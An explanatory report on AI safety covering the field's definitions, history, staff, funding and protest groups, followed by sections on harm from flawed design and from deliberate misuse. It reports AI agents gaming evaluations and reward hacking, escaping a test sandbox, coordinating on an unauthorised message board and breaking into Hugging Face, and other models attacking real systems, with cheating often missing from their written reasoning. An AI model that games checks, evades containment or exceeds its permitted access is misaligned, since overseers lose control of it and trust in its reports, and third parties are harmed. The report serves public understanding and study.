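# What AI safety aims to prevent: accidents, misuse and the dispute over the field's scope

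## What AI safety covers and how its scope grew

AI safety is a research field and movement that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The broadest common definition covers preventing accidents, misuse and any other harmful consequences of AI systems, and it includes creating laws and professional norms as well as technical research. Many people in the field give special weight to the possibility that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Others think this emphasis is a mistake, and the two groups often mean different things by "AI safety".

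Other definitions are narrower. *What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists accidents (errors, brittleness), misuse (fraud, cyberattacks) and loss of human control, which it describes as systems pursuing goals in unsafe ways. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology defines AI safety much more narrowly, as technical research on unintended behaviour in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data. Engineers can validate an aircraft's control system until its chance of failure is extremely low, but they have no comparable guarantee for a machine-learning system, which may fail in a situation that nobody foresaw.

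CSET sorts the resulting problems into three categories. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that its human operators can analyse and understand it. Specification means that its behaviour matches what its designer intended. The definition excludes how operators are trained and how AI is fitted into existing organisations, though CSET thinks both deserve attention.

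When a fraudster uses voice-cloning software, the software works as its makers designed it. Because there is no unintended behaviour to study, the case falls outside CSET's definition of AI safety, though Stanford's includes it. CSET does study deliberate harm, but not under the label "AI safety". *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by CSET, draws on more than 200 real incidents and divides the ways they came about into intentional and unintentional ones.

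CSET and Stanford HAI also differ, less obviously, in whose wishes count. CSET's "specification" refers to the intentions of the system's designer, while Stanford HAI wants AI aligned with human intentions and with "societal values". A pricing program that helps landlords push up rents might do what its designer intended but conflict with societal values.

### The basic terms

In this report, an accident is harm from an AI system behaving in a way that its developers and users did not intend, even if somebody was negligent. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver, whose job was to catch such failures, had been looking at a phone. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) expected failures to do more harm as machine learning spread to power plants, hospitals, financial markets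 and weapons.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A small-scale example is a caller who uses AI to clone a grandson's voice and asks his grandmother for bail money.

Structural risk is harder to picture because it has no culprit and no malfunction. The term covers harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and competition, or from how these shape AI. Changing one actor's behaviour would barely reduce this harm. In hiring, for example, applicants use chatbots to send hundreds of letters, employers buy software to filter them, and applicants respond by sending more. Hiring gets worse for nearly everyone, but an applicant who goes back to writing three careful letters by hand only hurts her own chances.

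Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. For example, a chatbot asked for frank criticism of a business plan may praise it instead, because its developers trained it on the ratings of people who liked praise. Misalignment is one of several causes of accidents, as is a broken sensor. The most extreme concern is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

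Two more terms describe the size of a harm, whatever its cause. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass death or the collapse of essential services. A national power cut that lasted for weeks would qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual comparison is an asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but it was a catastrophe rather than an existential one because humanity recovered.

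### What the field added, and when

The oldest of these concerns is misalignment, though the word came later. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1949 that giving a learning machine more independence gives it more room to act against its makers' wishes. In a 1960 essay in *Science*, he warned that a machine may act so fast that people see what it is doing only when it is too late to interfere. He argued that they should therefore be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

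Few researchers took this up for forty years. The next addition came from outside the universities, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began to argue for "friendly AI". He expected that a sufficiently capable system would redesign itself, become far more intelligent than people, and keep whatever goals it had at the start. Its designers would therefore have to get those goals right beforehand. His argument added extinction to the field's concerns, and professional AI researchers kept their distance for a long time. A panel of their main American association, which met in 2008 and 2009, was sceptical of the radical scenarios but wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems.

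AI safety became respectable around 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* the year before, bringing the extinction argument to general readers. In January 2015 the non-profit Future of Life Institute released an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Dozens of AI experts signed it at first, and more than 8,000 people eventually did, including Yann LeCun, who has since become one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings. His signature did not contradict that criticism, because the research priorities that accompanied the letter listed employment, autonomous weapons and legal liability alongside the long-term control of very capable machines, and did not rank them. The institute also gave out $6.5 million in research grants that year.

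After that, the scope widened every year or two. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave machine-learning researchers a set of problems about accidents that they could study with existing systems. A 2018 report on malicious use added misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk.

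Governments became involved in AI safety in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its declaration was signed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and by the European Union. The summit dealt mainly with the risk of misuse and loss of control from frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British and American governments each set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models, and both renamed theirs in 2025. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025. The report covers malfunctions, misuse and disruption to society, so by then a view close to the 2019 objection had official standing. The diplomatic consensus has since weakened. In September 2026,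 20 countries and the European Union called for human control over AI in a non-binding declaration, which neither the United States nor China signed.

### Who belongs to the movement in 2026

Newcomers to AI safety did not displace the people already working in it, so the field now includes researchers inside the AI companies, university groups, the state institutes, independent laboratories, policy organisations, charitable funders and street campaigners.

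Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from September 2026, separates "safetyists" from effective altruists. Safetyists worry about catastrophic and existential outcomes, and the most famous is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good through careful, often quantitative reasoning, and it turned from global poverty towards risks to humanity's long-term future. The guide oversimplifies when it says that effective altruists generally supply the money while safetyists do the research and campaigning, since it counts Yudkowsky as an effective altruist and he has spent his career on research and public warnings. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, more accurately describes the two groups as distinct but deeply entangled, because effective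 altruism supplied much of AI safety's early talent and money, and leading figures still share donors and conferences.

Texas Public Radio treats AI ethics as a separate camp. The term refers to the research community concerned mainly with bias, privacy, labour, accountability and other harms that AI already causes. Some of its members regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Whether the community's work counts as AI safety depends on how the field is defined, and so does any estimate of the field's size.

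About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from roughly 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures come from staff estimates, based largely on organisations' websites, for 70 technical and 45 other organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool. The method undercounts in some places and overcounts in others. It misses academics who work on safety without calling it that, and many Chinese institutes. The estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is ten people, but one of its researchers counts about 18. A Cambridge centre is counted as 25 people, though perhaps only a quarter of them work on the risks of highly advanced AI.

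The number of safety staff at the companies is the largest uncertainty. The 2025 list has 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives her count of people working on AI safety as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4%, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. The two OpenAI figures are six months apart and cannot both describe the same kind of job. The first presumably covers a core of researchers and the second a wider set of safety roles, but Mentat notes that the column's count is not clearly defined. Using the column's larger company total in the 2025 list would bring the field to about 1,400 people.

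Even that figure is probably too low by now. Training fellowships, the usual way into technical work, expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, more than everyone on the 2025 list. Many of these programmes are short and some graduates don't find jobs in the field, so not all graduates can be added to the total. The workforce in late 2026 is probably somewhere above 1,500, but this is only a guess.

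### Money

Funding has grown faster than staff. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the charitable grants platform Manifund, covers 13 funders that together gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
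| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

The second column is less reliable than the first because it consists largely of plans and estimates, and it counts some money twice where one funder gives to another. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare. Manifund extrapolated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. By November, the foundation had not published a list of recipients. Neither column includes what companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

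Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation, the largest funder, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its 2025 figure is lower than Manifund's because Manifund added up the public grant lists of two whole funds. On either figure, Coefficient supplied around seven in ten of the philanthropic dollars counted for 2025.

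This concentration of funding makes it harder for the field to claim independent judgement. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz also pays for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The second-largest funder in 2026 would be the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in one of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. The field also can't easily turn so much money into work. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory with about ten staff on the 2025 list, and Coefficient says a shortage of its own staff time is the main limit on its impact.

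### The campaigners

Protest is the newest part of the movement and is still small. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a halt to the development of more powerful frontier models. Stop AI followed in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports PauseAI's account that Stop AI's founders left because PauseAI would not let them break the law in their protests. Members of Stop AI have since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. A third group, Pull the Plug, started in Britain around the turn of 2026 and demands citizens' assemblies with binding power over how companies develop AI. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reposted newspaper report from the autumn, puts the group's membership at about 300 and says that its anonymous backer works in the AI industry.

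Attendance at AI protests has risen from a very low base. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. PauseAI and Pull the Plug's march there in February 2026 had about 300 at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports hundreds at a later march in the city. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports just over 200 at a July march in San Francisco, where several of the companies are based.

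Interest jumped after two events in 2026. In the summer, OpenAI's software agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Formosa Deportiva reports that volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, by then active in 17 countries, doubled to about 100 a week after the first event and reached 681 in the week of the second. Signing up takes little effort, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people will stay.

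The campaigners have also exposed the older movement's insularity. According to Transformer, AI safety specialists for years preferred closed meetings with executives and officials to public persuasion, partly because they worried that publicity would start a race to build the systems they feared. In a survey of 17 prominent figures in the field about its mistakes, insularity was among the most common answers. Broadening the movement also carries risks. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

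### Two questions to keep apart

At the London march in February, people who feared extinction walked beside people who objected to AI's effects on jobs and art. Both groups wanted AI development to slow down, but they would probably have disagreed about two other questions, which people tend to treat as one when they argue about AI safety.

One question is whether harm arises from a flaw in a system, a deliberate act, or competition that no single actor controls. The other is which harm should come first. Some would start with extinction and loss of control, some with the harms people suffer now, and some would handle AI much as societies have handled earlier technologies. An answer to one question does not settle the other. For example, someone who fears misuse most may be thinking of an engineered pandemic or of telephone fraud, and someone who puts present harms first may blame careless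 engineers, ill-intentioned employers, or market pressure against caution.

Incident records and experiments can provide considerable evidence about how AI systems cause damage, but only indirect evidence about priorities. Priorities also depend on forecasts about AI systems that do not exist yet and on how much weight people give to the distant future.

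## Harm from flawed design

On one view, AI does harm when the system itself behaves in a way that neither its makers nor its users wanted. People who hold this view accept that criminals use AI and that companies race each other, but they think that preventing unintended behaviour is AI safety's particular task and that most other protection depends on it.

Police already investigate people with bad intentions, and regulators restrain companies with bad incentives, but no older profession has a method for making a trained system reliably do what its developers meant. Defences against misuse also depend on being able to do this. A chatbot refuses to help a poisoner because its developers trained it to refuse, and if training often produces behaviour that developers did not intend, some refusals will fail too. A law requiring AI systems to behave well would achieve little if companies did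 not know how to comply.

The problem should also grow as systems become more capable. If a system only gives advice, a person can catch its errors, but a system that acts by itself may do damage before anyone looks. Arguments about extinction extend this reasoning to systems far more capable than people. The case for working on unintended behaviour doesn't depend on those arguments, since a hospital or a bank already has reason to worry about it.

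### Why "bad programming" only partly fits

Programmers write the instructions in a conventional program, so if payroll software pays someone twice, an engineer can in principle find the faulty line. The developers of a modern AI system also write code, but much of it runs a training process. They choose examples and a way of scoring the system, and training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it scores well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour, so a fault in it may not trace back to any line of code.

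The fault may lie in the objective. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a well-known case from about ten years ago, in which a system playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. The fault may also lie in the data, if the examples leave out situations the system will meet later, or in the testing, if nobody checks the situation in which the system fails.

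Ordinary bugs still matter. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent (an AI system that takes actions such as running programs) whose training task was to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a security hole in the set-up, copied the original and received a high score. The hole was an ordinary programming error, but the score also made similar behaviour more likely in future, and closing the hole would not undo that.

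### The five problems of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave this view its standard form. It traces accidents to poor design, where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. People also disagree about whether "accident" is a good word for harm that somebody could have foreseen.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that public discussion had focused too much on superintelligence and become needlessly speculative. It used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five more practical problems, which it grouped by where the design goes wrong.

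The designer may have written down the wrong objective. One result is negative side effects, such as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to a mess and its reward doesn't include a penalty for breaking it. The designer can add that penalty but cannot list everything a robot might damage. Penalising every change to the room does not work either, because the robot would then resist changes that people make. The other result is reward hacking, in which the robot finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could shut its eyes.

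Alternatively, the designer may know the right objective but find it too laborious to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones. Asking everyone in the office about every object would settle each case, but nobody would put up with it. Training therefore relies on signs that are easier to check, such as whether the floor looks clean, and these are sometimes wrong. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called the problem of supervising a system under these conditions scalable oversight.

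Learning may still go wrong when the objective is right. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a robot experiment with mopping techniques without letting it try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The fifth problem, distributional shift, arises when the robot moves somewhere unlike the place where it trained. For example, habits that were harmless in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

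Amodei and colleagues argued that wrong objectives have recurring causes and can't each be put down to one careless designer. A robot sees only part of the world, so its designer must base rewards on what the robot can observe. More complicated systems also contain more loopholes. And a measure that tracks the real goal in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system works hard to raise it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

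### The cleaning robot in numbers

Suppose an office has ten messes when a cleaning robot starts its shift. At the end, the robot earns one point for each of the ten that its camera cannot see. Its owner wants the messes cleaned up, so the true value of the shift is the number the robot cleans up. A competent robot can clean up eight.

| What the robot does | Pieces in view at the end | Measured reward | Pieces actually left | True value |
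|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cleans | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Covers its camera | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Once the robot happens to cover its camera, training will reinforce that over cleaning, because covering the camera scores ten points and cleaning scores eight. Reward equals true value when the robot does nothing, cleans badly or cleans well, so a designer who tested only those cases would find no fault. The designer might first discover the problem in a better robot that could reach its own camera.

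Capping the reward at eight points would not help, since covering the camera would still earn as much as cleaning and take less effort. It might help to have an inspector visit one shift in ten and fine the robot *F* points if she finds the camera covered. Covering it would then earn 10 − *F*/10 points on average, which is less than the eight points for cleaning only if the fine is more than 20. Such a fine works only if the inspector notices the trick. If the robot pushes all the mess under a rug and she doesn't look there, it still earns ten points.

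### Goals specified badly and goals learned wrongly

The robot that covers its camera does exactly what it is rewarded for. A robot can also fail when its reward is right. Suppose the owner personally checks every room, rewards the robot for each piece of rubbish it removes and deducts heavily for anything valuable it throws away. The robot trains only at night, when the staff have taken their belongings home and everything on the floor is rubbish. It scores perfectly in training, but when it later works a day shift, it throws away a handbag.

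The owner would have penalised this, but no handbag came up in training. "Remove rubbish" and "clear the floor" earned identical scores at night, so nothing in the scores favoured one over the other. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. In the unfamiliar setting, the robot clears the floor as skilfully as before, but the owner wanted only the rubbish removed.

One can tell the two failures apart by the score the harmful act would have received. A high score means that the designer specified the goal badly, and a low one suggests that the system learned a well-specified goal wrongly. The two failures need different remedies. A better measure would stop the robot from covering its camera but would not fix the handbag failure, which needs more varied training. In a large model, both failures can occur together, and developers cannot simply read the model's goal from the numbers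 inside it.

### How often frontier models cheat

Several groups have measured reward hacking by recent models, with very different results. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, much as Amodei and colleagues had proposed planting loopholes as "trip wires". The rate of reward hacking ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to 76.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Five of the seven agents were above 50%. Adding a prompt about valid methods lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

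Some other tests found much less cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rates ran from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But in *SpecBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 cheated 84% of the time on one set of coding tasks. A model has no single rate of cheating, because the figure depends on which shortcuts are available, how hard the honest route is and what the researchers count as cheating. It also depends on how long the agent works. *SpecBench* found that the gap between measured and real performance widened as agents took more steps.

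This makes trends hard to establish. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that rates generally rose with successive releases across five sets of agent tasks, until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The paper reports this rise without attributing it to the models themselves, because some tasks offered more opportunities to cheat than others.

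In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers tests in which models must hack a simulated computer network without breaking the rules of the exercise. Every model cheated in some runs, and AISI found no clear relation between cheating and capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports a rate of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates are minimums because the automated monitor AISI used can miss cases.

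When AISI researchers asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't always mention the cheating either, so a developer can't find out whether a model has cheated just by asking it or reading its reasoning. AISI also points out that cheating could do more harm even if it doesn't become more frequent, because a more capable model can cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

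### The Hugging Face incident

Reward hacking did serious damage outside a laboratory in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a practice program and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face.

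OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at the company investigating what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in total. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

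The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag without doing the task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it and reject a dishonest route. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either reading, the agents' aim was a passing score, not money or sabotage. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the flag had been obtained.

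The attack had more than one cause. The test was defective because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The training goal was also badly specified, like the robot's reward for an empty camera view. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts and were sometimes rewarded for it.

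The message board looks more like behaviour learned in one setting and carried into another. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a shared task through an approved tool. It believes that agents generalised from this training and began to communicate where they weren't permitted to. When this happened in training, the reward sometimes reinforced it, so generalisation was not the only cause.

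People also missed warnings. One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant these were. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

METR's account is the best independent evidence on the incident, but it has limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and it could redact non-public information. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models. The finding about motive is based on what the agents wrote while they worked, and AISI's results show that such writing can be incomplete. Still, many agents wrote plainly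 that the attack was outside their assigned task. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

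The main cause was human error. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the computers were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests. When the models came across real organisations, they treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the facts it published mostly support it, since the models were told to attack, given a false description of their surroundings and left connected to the internet.

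The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Software it put online ran on 15 real computers. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found this progression from oldest to newest somewhat encouraging but warned against drawing much from three separate cases.

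The first search missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds this fourth case, which occurred in January 2026 during tests by the same partner and involved the same error. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

A separate incident is harder to blame on the set-up. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks over 122 runs. It had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. During these tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed the run from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in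 between 0% and 13% under similar conditions. Because the conditions were similar, much of the difference must lie in the models. However, the replays cover a single moment in a single run, so they provide little evidence of how often such moments arise.

All these cases are accidents as Amodei and colleagues defined the word, but they need different fixes. Anthropic's partner could have prevented four breaches by checking a network connection. A similar check would not have been enough at OpenAI, because its agents got around the restrictions on their connection.

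### Will commerce fix these faults?

A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still see no need for a separate field of AI safety. Early software crashed often, and companies improved it because customers disliked crashes. An agent that fakes its results is likewise a bad product, so the company that sells it already has a reason to fix it.

Some of the evidence supports the sceptic. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. After the Hugging Face attack, it tested its models with the instructions and software that surround them in its commercial products, and found that their tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A second AI model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but commercial pressure very likely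 reduces the failures that customers see every day.

But customers can only punish failures they notice. If an agent makes a faulty program pass its tests, the buyer sees a success and may pay for more of the same. AISI considers cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, such as in AI safety research. In such work, the market rewards results that look good, just as the robot is rewarded when things look clean to its camera.

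Customers also pay for persistence, one of the qualities that caused the trouble. An agent that keeps working on a hard problem for hours is more useful than one that gives up, and OpenAI calls such persistence crucial for complex tasks. But OpenAI also found that the longer its agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Because persistence is useful, a company can't remove it like a bug and has to teach an agent when to stop, which is an alignment problem.

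Making each agent a hundred times less likely to start an attack might not prevent the worst cases or make the damage a hundred times smaller, because agents copy and build on each other's discoveries. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent set up the main message board, another found leaked Hugging Face passwords, and hundreds followed. Safeguards in finished products did not protect Hugging Face, because the attack came from a test that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards to see what its models could do.

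People close to the incident do not expect a quick fix. "It's not something you can solve overnight," said Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, in NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Researchers also doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Cheating by frontier models was public knowledge more than a year before AISI's tests, yet every model AISI tested still cheated, which supports the view that the problem is deep. OpenAI and the researchers may both gain from that view, because it excuses the company and justifies the research. The case for doubting them would be much stronger if cheating fell across all developers on tests with shortcuts the models had not met before, but test results so far conflict on whether it is falling.

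## Harm from deliberate misuse

Even if better training fixed every fault described in the last section, AI could still be dangerous because some people want to do harm. A system that reliably does what its user intends is more useful to a fraudster or a terrorist than one that often fails. People who worry most about misuse therefore regard alignment as incomplete protection. Their concern doesn't depend on any theory about what goals AI might develop, since criminals, spies and hostile governments already exist.

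Many people who want to do harm are held back by a shortage of skill, labour or willing accomplices. Someone who would like to break into a bank's computers usually doesn't know how, and someone planning a large fraud has to recruit helpers who may talk. An AI system that can write software and hold a thousand conversations at once supplies some of what they lack. It also helps the bank's security staff, but an attacker needs to find only one gap in everything they protect. The most extreme worry is about biological and chemical weapons. Yoshua Bengio warned the US Senate in 2023 that more capable systems could enable such attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* (September 2026).

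Malice also makes the engineering harder, because an attacker looks for ways around a safeguard. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) compares the problem to sending a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, lets the recipient detect that static has garbled the message. It does not protect against an enemy who alters the text and computes a new checksum to match, so cryptographers use secret keys.

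Like CSET, Lin and colleagues would reserve "safety" for unintended harm. They use "security" for protection against attack, roughly as Britain's institute did when it changed its name, but they mean attacks on the AI system itself. A swindler who asks a chatbot to write a friendly email intends harm but doesn't attack the system, so this kind of misuse fits awkwardly under either word.

### The 2018 report

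*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the first comprehensive treatment of deliberate AI misuse. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, a digital-rights group and OpenAI, and the report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. They considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They distinguished misuse from AI safety, which they took to mean preventing unintended harm.

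One scenario in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" involves an office-cleaning robot, like the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but the harm comes from an assassin rather than a design flaw. The assassin hides a bomb in the robot, which sweeps a ministry's corridors alongside the ministry's own robots and detonates the bomb when it recognises the finance minister.

The report by Brundage and colleagues divides threats by what they endanger. Digital security covers attacks on computers, and on people through their computers. Physical security covers drones and other machines that attackers use as weapons or cause to crash. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video. The researchers thought political threats were most serious in authoritarian states, but they also feared harm to public debate in democracies.

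*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, expected AI to change threats in three ways. AI would expand existing threats, because cheaper attacks let more people attack more often and make more targets worth attacking. It would introduce new threats, such as convincing imitations of a particular person's voice, or tricks that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. It would also make the typical attack more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

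Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken the trade-off between quality and quantity that had protected people from attacks such as fraudulent email. Suppose a fraudster can spend a week either sending 100,000 identical messages, of which one in 10,000 works, or researching and writing 50 personal ones, of which one in ten works. He would catch ten people the first way and five the second. With software that writes personal messages as quickly as identical ones, he could send 100,000 personal messages and, at the same success rate, catch 10,000 people. The real figure would be far lower, because recipients would grow more suspicious and email filters would improve.

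### Measuring uplift

A criminal who uses AI may have succeeded anyway. The question for policy is how much difference the model made, which researchers call uplift. It is the chance of success with the model minus the chance without it:

*uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)*

People without the model still have search engines, books and videos. If 2% of them succeed at a task, and 3% of people who also have the model succeed, the uplift is one percentage point. The same result sounds more alarming when described as a success rate 1.5 times as high.

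How much a given uplift matters depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. If 1,000 people try, raising their success rate by one percentage point means ten more successes. Ten more telephone frauds would barely change the crime figures, but ten more engineered epidemics would be a catastrophe. Biology therefore gets more attention than the number of known attempts alone would justify.

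### The biology trial

Most public studies of uplift in biology have asked people to find information or plan an experiment on paper. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had people do laboratory work instead. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that does not cause disease.

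The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no scientific instruction. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three, as did five without it.

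| Outcome | With AI (%) | Internet only (%) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: researchers' planning assumption | 40.4 | 18.8 | +21.6 |
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0 | 12.0 | +15.0 |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2 | 6.6 | −1.4 |
| Growing cells only: actual result | 68.8 | 55.3 | +13.5 |

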